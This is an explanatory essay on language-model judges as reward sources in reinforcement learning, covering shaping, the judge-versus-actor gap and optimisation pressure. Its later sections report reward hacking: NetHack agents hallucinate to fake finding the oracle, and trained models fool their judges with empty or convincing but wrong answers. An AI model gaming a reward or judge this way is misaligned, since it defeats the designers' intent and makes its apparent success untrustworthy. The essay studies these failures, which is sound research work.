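The best potential would be the value function of an optimal player. In the key example, that gives a potential of 0.81 when the agent holds the key and 0.729 when it stands beside the key without holding it. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and dropping it gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.15. The agent can recognise the mistake without waiting to see whether it reaches the goal. Rough guesses can help too. In the 1999 experiments, potentials based on the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed cut learning time substantially.

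Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that an agent learning in this way makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates already include the potential. The judge's forecast is therefore a first guess that experience can correct. Experience can't correct a score that the agent receives as a reward, because that score is part of what the agent is trying to maximise.

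### What a poor judge does to learning

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) compared the two uses of a judge's scores in training simulated robot arms. Small vision language models compared pairs of pictures of the scene, and a network learned from their answers to score pictures. Some agents received the scores directly, and others received the change in potential. Both groups also received a reward for having the object where it belonged.

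In the five main tasks, rewarding agents directly for the judge's score helped them learn to open a window and a microwave. It interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch, where agents could settle on worse policies. Rewarding them for the change in potential sped up learning in all five tasks compared with the task's reward alone, even though the judges labelled only 55 to 75 per cent of the picture pairs correctly. Always choosing the first picture would have been correct for 49.5 per cent. In two further tasks, opening a drawer and a door, the judges were no more accurate than this baseline, yet the agents still did slightly better than those without a judge.

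Müller and Kudenko then replaced the judge with artificial labels of known accuracy on the door task. Even when every label was wrong, the agents learned to open the door. They started slowly but ended up ahead of agents trained without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suspect that following the wrong labels still made the agents explore more. If so, some of the benefit in their other experiments may have come from extra exploration rather than the judge's knowledge.

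The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent finds it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) had already shown that the speed depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the size of the task's reward. In the robot experiments, the potential was kept below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which gave a reward of 1, would always be worthwhile.

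*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system that learns from a language model's feedback should use potential-based shaping or explicitly justify not using it. Motif has a fairly good justification. Many of its agents received reward only from the judge, and without a task reward, potential-based shaping makes every policy equally good because they all have the same return, −Φ(s₀). Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the task's reward. It suits designers who trust that reward and want agents to learn from it faster, whereas Motif's agents got much of their advantage by pursuing something better than the game score.

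### Preferences that ignore the past or go out of date

A count requires recognising when an event has happened before, which is easy with short text messages but difficult with camera images. Klissarov and colleagues therefore tried replacing the count with an instruction to the judge to avoid repetitive sequences. They showed it two sequences of observations from NetHack instead of two single messages. Agents trained on the resulting reward explored about as well as agents with the count.

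This worked only when the reward depended on the agent's recent history and the judge kept comparing new sequences while the agent learned. When the reward depended only on the current observation, performance was very poor. In the key example, the hundredth pick-up looks exactly like the first, so such a reward would be the same for both.

Performance also collapsed when the researchers collected all the preferences in advance. They attribute this to the agent's policy, which changes constantly during training and leads it into situations unlike those the judge compared. They support the explanation with a theoretical analysis that treats the judge's score as a heuristic h, a rough forecast that the agent uses in place of part of its own planning:

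new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), with a new discount factor of λγ

Here h(s′) is the forecast for the next situation, averaged over the possible outcomes of the action. If λ is 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the forecast for everything after that. If λ is 1, it ignores the forecast. In the analysis, some of the error comes from errors in the forecast for the situations the agent reaches, so a forecast fitted once to old data can become less accurate as the agent changes.

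Motif used preferences over single messages, all collected in advance, and still did well. This was presumably because its count provided a simple memory of the current game that stayed up to date however the agent played. Potential-based shaping can also use a judge that is updated during training, since the guarantee still holds if the potential changes over time.

### Who is expected to act next

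Every forecast of this kind assumes that a reasonably competent player will act next, since an open door, for example, is valuable only if somebody goes through it. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences depend on "some intuitive assumption about a policy". This would explain why the scores matched the value functions of well-trained agents better than those of beginners. It also explains the problem with armour and weapons, which are useful to the players people write about but not to an agent that can't equip them.

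*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the assumption by asking the judge what the agent has already accomplished. Two agents that have found the same key have made the same progress, even if one of them will never find the door. In tests on household tasks and science experiments in text environments, seven models picked the more advanced of two situations 92.5 per cent of the time on average.

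To turn these judgements into a potential, they gave the judge a list of milestones for each task, based on the task description and one successful expert run. They then trained three small language models as agents, rewarding them for changes in potential as well as for final success. In all six combinations of model and environment, the agents' success rate was 3 to 8 percentage points higher than that of agents rewarded only for final success.

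Zhao and colleagues gave up the exact cancellation so that an agent's credit would depend on how it reached the outcome. They discounted later rewards more steeply than the formula for the potential does. If the discount factor for later rewards were 0.45 instead of 0.9, one round of picking up and dropping the key would be worth 0.225 instead of 0.

Progress is also harder to separate from forecasting than their definition suggests. Finding a key counts as progress only because someone is expected to open a door with it. For the household tasks, the researchers treated the situation with fewer remaining steps in an expert plan as the more advanced of the two. They describe this as a stand-in for progress already made, and say the ordering looked right when they inspected it. But the number of remaining steps is itself a forecast, and it assumes an expert player.

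## Why judging is often easier than acting, and when it is not

A judge doesn't have to be an expert to rate a situation on the assumption that an expert will act next. A passenger who can't drive will still notice that the car is on the wrong side of the road. A guiding principle of Motif, by Klissarov and colleagues, is that it is "often easier to evaluate than to generate". If they are right, a language model that would play NetHack badly may still judge situations in the game well enough to train an agent that plays it well.

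### Where the claim comes from

Klissarov and colleagues cite two sources for the principle, and neither supports it very directly. The older one is *Verification, The Key to AI*, a short essay by Sutton (2001), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He argued that an AI system can build up reliable knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. His example was chess. Programmers gave many early chess programs rules about which moves to make in which positions. As the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs needed constant repair. Programs that search, such as Deep Blue, don't need these rules, because they check each possible move by working out what it leads to.

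Sutton argued that an AI has to be able to check what it knows, but in a companion note dated the day before, he stressed how hard checking is (Sutton, 2001). The claim that there is a book on the table is short, but verifying it involves what a robot would see and feel while picking the book up. "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" is also short, but to verify it the robot needs working routines for finding the stairs, going down them and recognising the lunchroom.

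For Sutton, verifying a belief means testing it against one's own experience, as a robot can check whether something is a chair by trying to sit on it. Llama 2, the judge in Motif, never tests its judgments this way. Its judgment that an open door is desirable comes from what people have written, and only an agent that also receives the game's own reward can verify it.

The other source is a conference lecture by an OpenAI co-founder, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023). Schulman described training on human preferences as a chain of approximations to what people really want, each of which can move the result further from that goal. The lecture's theme is closer to a warning about relying on judges than to a claim that judging is easier than acting, which does not appear in the abstract.

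The speaker in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a recorded talk, calls it a general principle that judging is often easier than acting, and gives an example from software. People often miss subtle bugs in a large program, but if a language model points out a possible bug, they can check it much more easily than they could have found it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but can be tried out quickly.

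These examples are convincing, but they involve fairly limited kinds of checking. Confirming one suspected bug is much less work than making sure a program has no bugs, and a website that works when somebody tries it may still be insecure.

### What makes judging easier

A judge can have four advantages over a player, and a task may offer only some of them. One is that checking a solution can take less computation than finding one. Checking a completed sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while solving it may require trying many combinations. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Most of them believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. This advantage has little to do with Motif, because there is no rule that Llama 2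 could have applied to the message "The door opens." to establish that it was good news.

A judge also doesn't need to know how to act. Klissarov and colleagues gave their model only rough descriptions of events and did not require it to understand the available actions, which in some environments are continuous movements. To play NetHack, the model would have needed a description of the whole screen, and it would have had to find the door on the map, move the character there and choose the right command. To judge the message about the door, it only had to know what doors are for. A separate agent learned how to play by trial and error over two billion steps.

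The judge's answer can also be much coarser than the player's. Motif's judge had three possible answers, whereas a robot arm has to move by the right amount in the right direction. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) make a similar point about factual questions in *The Future of Facts*. A language model usually verifies an answer by choosing between a few words, such as "true" and "false", but to generate one it has to produce a whole sequence, and each additional word is another chance to go wrong. However, a coarse answer is also easier to guess. Tossing a coin to choose between two situations gives the right answer half the time, so a judge's raw accuracy makes it look better than it is.

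Finally, a judge can make many mistakes and still be useful if the mistakes are independent. Suppose that a judge is right 70 per cent of the time and compares the same two situations 11 times. The majority is right if at least six of the comparisons are right, which has a probability of

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 11 comparisons are right. If an actor is also right 70 per cent of the time but has to get 11 steps right in a row, it succeeds with probability 0.7¹¹, or about 0.02.

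The comparison is a little unfair to the actor, since players can recover from many of their mistakes. An actor could also decide each step by a majority vote of 11 answers, and it would then complete all 11 steps about 41 per cent of the time. But this would take 121 answers, and its errors would still accumulate from step to step, while the judge's errors cancel out.

In Motif, a common message appears in many different pairs, and the reward model must give it a single score that fits all of them reasonably well. This limits the effect of any one wrong answer from the judge, so the judge did not have to compare the same pair repeatedly.

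### Errors that a vote does not remove

Shared errors do not average out. Suppose the judge misunderstands a fifth of the questions, and answers those correctly only 20 per cent of the time and the rest 82.5 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is still 70 per cent. Taking the majority of 11 answers raises this only to about 80 per cent, and more comparisons cannot raise it further, because voting makes the judge wrong nearly every time on the questions it misunderstands.

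A language model is likely to repeat its errors because all its answers come from the same training. If it wrongly answers that a staircase up leads deeper into the dungeon, it will mostly give the same answer when asked ten more times.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, show how useful a majority vote can be and how it fails. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without giving it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one. At its best, the model was roughly twice as accurate on new problems as before training. With two of the three sets of training problems, it did about as well as a model rewarded for correct answers.

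With the third set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. It earned the maximum reward because its solutions all agreed, even though agreement is evidence of correctness only when wrong solutions tend to differ from one another.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers call the difference between recognising a correct answer and producing one the generation-verification gap. Davidson and colleagues define one version of it for a model that checks its own answers. Let G be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Let a be the probability that it accepts an answer of its own that is correct, and b the probability that it rejects one that is wrong. The share of its answers that it judges correctly is

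V = G × a + (1 − G) × b

and the gap is Δ = V − G.

Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly, accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers and rejects 70 per cent of its wrong ones. Then V is 0.36 + 0.42 = 0.78, and the gap is 0.38. If the model kept only the answers it accepted, 67 per cent of them would be correct, up from 40 per cent.

This version can be misleading when a model is usually wrong. If the same model rejected every answer, it would be right about 60 per cent of them and have a gap of 0.2, although its judgement would be no use for finding correct answers. When Davidson and colleagues measure how well a model checks answers proposed by a user, they correct for this problem. They subtract the score that a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict:

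V′ = V − max(α, 1 − α)

where α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. Applied to the example, with α = 0.6, the correction gives 0.18 for the original judge and 0 for the one that rejects everything.

The result also depends on which wrong answers the researcher chooses. Rejecting "banana" as the capital of France is much weaker evidence of knowledge than rejecting "London". Similarly, when a model judges how desirable situations are, comparing finding a key with a fatal fall is a much easier test than comparing it with finding a lamp.

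### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

Davidson and colleagues used invented facts to see how the gap develops, because nobody can tell how often a real fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. They made up 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models from four families on sentences that stated these facts in different ways. During training, they tested whether each model could answer a question about a fact and whether it could tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

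The models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could do well above chance at checking an answer but almost never give it. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

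GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern when tested on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the least-documented facts. They could recognise but not state facts that were somewhat better documented, and could do both with well-documented ones. If the same is true of games, a model judging a game has the greatest advantage over one playing it when people have written about the game, but not exhaustively.

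In one respect, the models were worse at recognizing correct answers than at giving them. The researchers changed the answers to some of the invented facts and trained the models only on the new versions. The models then answered questions with the new answers and almost never the old ones, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both. Their training text included many sentences that stated the new answers and none that said the old ones were wrong.

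A model that judges desirability could make the same mistake when customs or medical advice change. It might approve of both a treatment that doctors have abandoned and its replacement, even though it would recommend only the replacement if asked what to take. Comparing the two treatments directly might help, but only if the model had learned which was out of date.

### The same games, judged and played

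Most situations in a game have no answer key from which to calculate the gap between judging and acting, so Klissarov and colleagues compared the two by their results. In addition to their 2024 comparison of ways to make a reward, they had GPT-4o play the games itself.

GPT-4o was more capable than the judges, Llama 3 and PaliGemma. All three models reasoned step by step, but the researchers also showed GPT-4o examples of good play and asked it to criticise and revise its choices. Even so, GPT-4o kept up with agents trained on the weaker models' preferences only in MiniWob, a set of web tasks where actions are close to ordinary language. It did not play well in Wordle, NetHack or MetaWorld.

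The comparison shows that a model's preferences can be more useful than its moves, but it does not isolate judging from acting. The agents had practised in each environment, while GPT-4o had to play without any training there, so part of the difference must come from practice. GPT-4o also had to choose the basic actions of each environment, which suits a language model badly when those actions are small movements of a robot arm. In *MaestroMotif*, the language model only had to direct ready-made skills, and the agents did much better than Motif's. Acting becomes easier for a language model when the actions are at about the same level of detail as its knowledge.

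To find out why GPT-4o had played badly, Klissarov and colleagues tested whether language models understood how the environments worked. In one test, the model was given the current observation and an action, and chose which of two observations came next. In the other, it was given two successive observations and chose which of two actions had led from the first to the second. One option was correct and the other was random, so guessing would have been right half the time. The model did relatively poorly on both.

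In these tests, the model only had to choose between two options, as Motif's judge did, and it still had trouble. So the question's easy format can't explain the judge's success, and its subject must have mattered more. People have written a great deal about what is worth having in life and in games, but much less about what appears on a screen after a particular key press.

Klissarov and colleagues say that something besides poor prediction must also have limited GPT-4o's performance in Wordle. They also note that a model can acquire missing knowledge through further training. When they tried this, training a model to judge damaged its existing abilities less than training it to act, which is a practical reason to use a model as a judge even when it could learn to act.

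GPT-4o is now an old model and was not designed to reason at length before each move, so its results don't establish how a current model would do, especially in a game where planning matters. More recent evidence from simpler environments suggests that judging can still improve acting. In the 2026 experiments by Shen and colleagues, a language-model agent completed far more household tasks when it used scores to choose among candidate actions. This improvement implies that the actions chosen using scores were, on the whole, better than the agent's first choices.

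A better test in NetHack would use the same current model as judge and as player, and let the player practise for as long as the judge's agent does. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* trains language models to play the game, so such practice is feasible. If the trained player did better than the judge's agent, judging would still be useful where such training is impossible, but it would no longer be clear that models know more about good situations than about good moves.

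### When producing is easier

People can usually understand more than they can produce. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that generative models, unlike people, learn to produce good work more effectively than they learn to understand it. One way to test this is to ask a model to produce an answer to a task, then ask it to pick the correct answer to the same task from a set of candidates.

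Despite the word "paradox", the formal hypothesis is only that a model will do worse at understanding than we would expect of a person who produces equally good work. A person might write correct answers to 70 per cent of questions and recognise them for 95 per cent. A model that writes 70 per cent and recognises 80 per cent fits the hypothesis, yet it is still better at recognising correct answers than at writing them. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with using models as judges, though it gives us reason not to assume that a model which writes like an expert will also judge like one.

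In mathematics, judging can be harder than acting. A beginning programmer can write a program that prints one word and stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Multiplying two large primes is also quick, but someone who sees only the product may need a lot of work to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. In both cases, the producer can stick to examples it understands, while the judge has to deal with whatever it receives.

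One reply is that the judge can often send back a program that is too complicated, or ask for the two primes. This is a good reply when a person is checking work they commissioned, but Motif's reward model had to score every message the agent came across.

In everyday examples, checking is also easy partly because the standards are modest. A reviewer can judge a scientific paper in much less time than it took to write, partly because nobody expects the reviewer to find every mistake. If a missed mistake were catastrophic, reviewing would take far longer. Judging that a situation is safe is similarly demanding, because one overlooked danger makes the judgement wrong.

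### Writing the rule instead of applying it

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that which task is easier depends on what a model has to produce. They gave models lists of 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Depending on the version of the task, the model judged each word separately, listed all the words that satisfied the rule, or wrote the rule as a short program, which the researchers ran on the list.

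They scored each result with a measure called F1, which penalises both missing words and wrongly included ones:

F1 = 2 × (correct words chosen) / (words chosen + words that satisfy the rule)

If six words satisfy the rule and a model lists four words, three of them correct, F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. A perfect list scores 1. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

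| Parameters | Listing the words | Judging each word | Writing the rule as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
| 7 billion | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| 14 billion | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |

Judging was easier for the models than listing, but writing the rule was easiest. The smallest model could write an almost perfect program but still misjudged many of the words that the program sorted correctly. This is probably because language models read text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes double letters hard to detect. When Chen and colleagues instead used rules about whole numbers, such as whether a number is even, the models' judgements scored between 0.94 and 1.00.

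More reasoning removed much of the gap between judging and listing. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 for listing words and 0.932 for judging them. With a small amount of reasoning, it scored 0.976 and 0.984. The reasoning presumably let it go through the list and apply the rule to each word before answering. In cases like this, the gap reflects how much work a model does before answering more than it reflects what the model knows.

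Reasoning helped less reliably when the models had no simple rule to apply. Chen and colleagues had them write test suites, which check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. The Qwen models were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 on the first set of problems, but the suites they wrote accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of the correct programs. Reasoning reduced the gap between judging programs and writing suites from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but produced no improvement for GPT-5.1.

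To find out what was wrong with the suites, the researchers replaced the incorrect expected outputs written by the 14-billion-parameter model with the outputs of a program known to work. The share of suites that accepted this program rose from 21 to 69 per cent, and the usable suites still rejected about 95 per cent of wrong programs. The model had chosen good inputs to test but had often failed to work out the correct outputs. Klissarov and colleagues found a similar weakness in games, where models could tell which events were worth pursuing but had trouble predicting what an action would do.

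These results help explain why rewards written as code succeed in some tasks and fail in others. When a short rule captures the goal, such as the distance between a gripper and a handle, a program will apply it more reliably than a model would. But no short rule covers everything that makes a negotiation polite or a lockdown acceptable. For goals like these, a model may judge cases well when it sees them, even if it would leave out important ones when writing a definition. This fits Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' finding that a model's comparisons worked better than rewards it wrote directly.

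### Judging a situation without an answer key

Judging whether a situation is good often differs from checking a sudoku or a program, because there is nothing to check the judgement against. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual and computational gaps from an aesthetic gap, where someone can recognise great writing but can't produce it or explain what makes it great. They note that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively. Desirability is also hard to measure when it depends on what people value, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as agreement with human raters or the success of agents trained on the judgements.

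Acting can be easier than judging when the consequences take a long time to appear. Writing a letter of resignation takes a few minutes, but it may take years to find out whether leaving the job was a good idea. A language model could write the letter perfectly and still be unable to judge reliably whether the person should send it.

Judging is easiest when the description includes whatever makes the situation good or bad. "The door opens." usually does. "You descend the stairs." often doesn't, because going deeper is a bad idea for a character close to death, and Motif's judge could not see the character's health. Models are also poor at noticing that something is missing. Chen and colleagues had them review lists of acceptable answers. The models reported a problem 30 percentage points more often when a wrong word had been added than when the list was correct. When a correct word had been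 removed, the difference was only 9 points, which could be due to chance. A judge given a description of a tidy kitchen may well overlook that it doesn't mention whether the stove is off.

The consequences also need to be familiar enough for the judge to recall. Most people know what usually follows from finding a key, and they have written about it often enough for a model to know too. If the judge has to work out what an unfamiliar machine will do, or what will happen after twenty moves by an opponent, it needs much of the knowledge a player needs, so judging is less of a shortcut compared with acting.

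Even with good forecasts, the judge needs a stated goal and options that clearly differ in how well they meet it. If the goal doesn't settle a trade-off, as with the lockdown rules, a model that has to answer will substitute its own weighting for other people's.

The last condition is that the situations were not selected for looking good to the judge. The agents whose games supplied Motif's messages were pursuing the game score, so they had no incentive to produce messages that Llama 2 would overrate. An agent trained on the judge's scores is rewarded for finding such messages, and it has billions of steps in which to do so.

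## What happens when an agent optimises the judgement

A judge can be right about almost every situation and still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose it badly overrates one situation in a hundred. An agent that moves at random seldom meets an overrated situation, so the error hardly matters. But suppose an agent tries 200 situations and returns to the one with the highest score. The chance that the judge overrates at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If it does, the agent will probably return to an overrated one.

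Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect without training anything. A small language model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them without running them. With one program per problem, the share that the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge picked its favourite of the 16, the difference grew to 59 points, because the judge accepted far more of them while the share that passed rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

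How much harm an error does depends on whether it recurs. Random errors largely cancel out, so they mainly slow the agent's learning. A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of situation does, so the agent can seek it out. Motif's reward model always gives a message the same score before the count reduces it, so any error left in the network after training is systematic for the agent. Examples include its bias towards long messages and its high score for "It's a wall."

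### Which errors training finds

An agent can exploit an error only if it runs into it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which flaw in a judge a model would exploit first. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as its only reward. Such judges sometimes accept replies that contain no mathematics at all. For 14 kinds of empty reply, the researchers measured how often the model produced it before training (p) and how often the judge accepted it (f). With N replies per training step, the expected number of rewarded replies of that kind is

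exposure = N × p × f

Each step used 256 replies. If 4 per cent of them are one kind of empty reply and the judge accepts half of those, it accepts about 5.1 per step. If another kind makes up only 1 per cent of replies but the judge accepts 90 per cent of those, it accepts about 2.3 per step. Optimisation should therefore favour the first kind, even though the judge rejects a larger share of it.

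The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. However, the researchers had taught the model to occasionally produce replies that exploited these flaws. Before that, it had produced only 19 such replies in about 175,000 answers, and three control runs without this training showed no exploitation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which flaw the model exploits first, but little evidence about how often exploitation happens without this training.

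Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, because of how the training method assigns credit. It compares each reply with seven others to the same problem, and a rewarded reply counts for more if few of the others earned a reward. If q is the share of the eight replies that the judge accepts, the credit for an accepted one is

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted reply's normalised advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one reply in eight and about 0.5 when it accepts six in eight. On a hard problem, a reply that fools the judge is often the only one rewarded, so the model learns a lot from it.

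The simplest remedy is to look for such flaws in advance and block them by rule. Lyu and colleagues estimated the model's habits from only 4,000 sample replies, about 5 per cent of what it writes in one training run. But when they blocked one flaw in each of four further runs, the model exploited another that the rule did not cover.

### Finding the oracle without leaving the first level

Motif's agents faced a very hard problem in the oracle task. The oracle is a character who lives more than five levels down in NetHack's dungeon, and the agent received the task's reward only on finding it. Agents trained on both this reward and the judge's preferences succeeded in about 30 per cent of games, while no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. When Klissarov and colleagues examined how the agents did it, they found that the agents almost never went past the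 first level. Instead, they had learned the following routine:

1. The agent stays alive for thousands of steps, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes the character hallucinate. Monsters now appear on the screen as other creatures, such as a yeti.
3. It finds another monster and avoids attacking it, even if the monster attacks first.
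4. If the character survives and is still hallucinating, the monster eventually appears as the oracle. The software checks only whether a nearby character looks like the oracle, so it declares the task complete.

This is reward hacking, which means collecting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The agents exploited a flaw in the task's reward rather than in the judge's assessments, but the judge made them capable of exploiting it.

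Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. The task's reward came only after the whole routine had worked, and agents trained only on that reward never discovered it. The judge's reward encouraged survival and fighting, but gave the agent no particular reason to stand peacefully beside a monster until the monster looked like somebody else. Agents trained on both rewards learned to stay alive and kill monsters, which made it possible for them to discover the routine. The judge may also have helped more directly, since the messages it scored highest included two prompts to eat a corpse.

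After a first success, the task's reward would have outweighed the judge's scores. The researchers multiplied the task's 50-point reward by 10 and the judge's scores by 0.1, so one success counted for 500, while a new message with a score of 1.6 counted for 0.16.

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that training on a combination of rewards produces unwanted behaviour that training on each reward separately does not. The description fits, but the task's reward was already defective. Agents trained on it alone didn't exploit the defect because they were too weak to find it, and a more capable agent might have found it without a judge. The case is therefore better evidence that a helpful reward can make an agent able to exploit a bad one than that two sound rewards can combine badly. Either way, a designer who tests each reward separately will miss the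 problem.

Agents trained on the preferences of the largest Llama 2 model completed the oracle task much more consistently than agents trained on those of the smaller models. They probably succeeded by the same routine, and if so, the more knowledgeable judge led to more reward hacking.

The researchers fixed the task by counting a success only if the agent was beside the oracle and not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved this "sober" version, though less often, so the judge's preferences did help with the intended task. Agents trained on the judge's preferences alone did only slightly better than the other methods. The fix is easy to program, but somebody first had to watch the agents and work out what they were doing, and until then a success rate of 30 per cent looked like a breakthrough.

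### The same request in other words

Klissarov and colleagues also had the judge relabel the messages using a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which one showed "improvement" and told the judge to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained on the resulting preferences and the original task reward went down the dungeon and looked for the oracle instead of using the hallucination routine.

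The small change in wording presumably altered some of the judge's preferences, which changed the reward enough for the agents to find a different solution first. The two prompts produced no significant difference in the task of maximising the game score. The researchers suggest that wording matters less when many kinds of behaviour lead to success. The oracle task has a narrow definition of success, so a slight push towards one route or the other may decide the outcome.

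Several words changed at once between the prompts, and nothing in them obviously discourages eating molds, so the result doesn't show that the second prompt is safer in general. The practical remedy is to train agents with several wordings and compare their behaviour. At the reported speed, relabelling all 500,000 pairs takes about 360 hours on one GPU for each wording, and new agents must then be trained on each set of labels. Even if those agents behave alike, the wordings could share a flaw.

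### What a model inherits from its judge

A judge's errors can also affect a model that has not found any trick. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to study what language models pick up from their judges. The models, called students, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". A student earned 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The graders included an answer key, several judges about as large as the students, and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

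A grader's knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. If a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the student memorised it for that question only. On training questions, judges rewarded their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Correct knowledge carried over no better. Students trained with the answer key or with Sonnet chose which questions to answer about as well as an untrained student that wrote 32 answers and abstained when those answers disagreed. The grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the student already gives, and that the grader is no longer available for new questions.

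A judge's doubts about a *kind* of question had a much stronger effect on the student. One judge, set to be strict, accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained student's answers. Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Republic. The student answered twelve of these correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. On questions that had not appeared in training, the trained student said "I don't know" for 98 per cent of the former states' capitals it had previously known. It still named the capitals of nearly all present-day states.

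Both the judge and the student had the knowledge. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct for the Roman Republic, but the strict setting required more than 0.98. When the researchers prevented the student from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94 per cent of the questions it had refused.

To confirm the cause, they copied a judge's verdicts at a milder setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the twelve verdicts about former states. The student refused 5 per cent of the new questions about former states when all twelve were accepted, and 90 per cent when all twelve were rejected.

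The experiment also shows the difference between random and systematic errors. The researchers added random rejections to the answer key until students trained on it abstained as often as students trained by the strict judges. One student refused 50 per cent of the former states' capitals it knew, compared with 89 to 98 per cent under the judges. Random errors were harmful too, but they made the student more cautious about everything instead of making it refuse almost all of one category. The student's overall accuracy and rate of abstention did not show which had happened.

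A vote among five judges did not help, since they all had the same doubts. The two students still lost 85 and 95 per cent of the category, the capitals of former states. Letting each student grade itself, with no judge, worked better. Before training, the student answered every question 32 times. If at least 20 of the 32 answers agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Students trained this way did about as well as those trained with the answer key and refused only 9 and 11 per cent of the questions about former states' capitals.

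This method requires 24,000 short answers in advance, fewer than the 30,720 calls a judge may have to handle in one run. It also needs some questions with known answers to decide how much agreement is enough. For one combination of student and questions, requiring agreement from 20 out of 32 answers was too lenient because the student was overconfident, and the result was 3.4 points worse on a 100-point scale than with the answer key. Sonnet also preserved the category and scored 2 points higher than the student's own vote, but it is a much larger model.

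These findings apply to games only indirectly. Yue and Vance did not test longer, open-ended answers, and their students could always get half a point by declining. An agent in NetHack gets no guaranteed reward for avoiding a kind of event, and the task's own reward may lead it to seek the event again if progress requires it. The agent also sees the same few messages repeatedly, so it matters less that knowledge of single cases doesn't carry over to others.

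The result about kinds seems more relevant, because Motif's reward model also extends scores from messages it has seen to similar ones. Its judge favoured messages about moving boulders. If it had wrongly judged a dozen of them undesirable, the agents might have stopped moving boulders altogether, even those blocking the way. Reversing the labels for one kind of event and training new agents would test this directly.

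### Language models that learn to fool a judge

The clearest measurements of models exploiting their judges come from school mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. In Zhou's main experiment, a language model with 4 billion parameters judged its own answers and trained on those judgements, using a format that discouraged reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the share it accepted did not rise in this way.

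The difference between acceptance and accuracy follows from three quantities. If A is the share of answers that are correct, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

gap = (1 − A) × F − A × M

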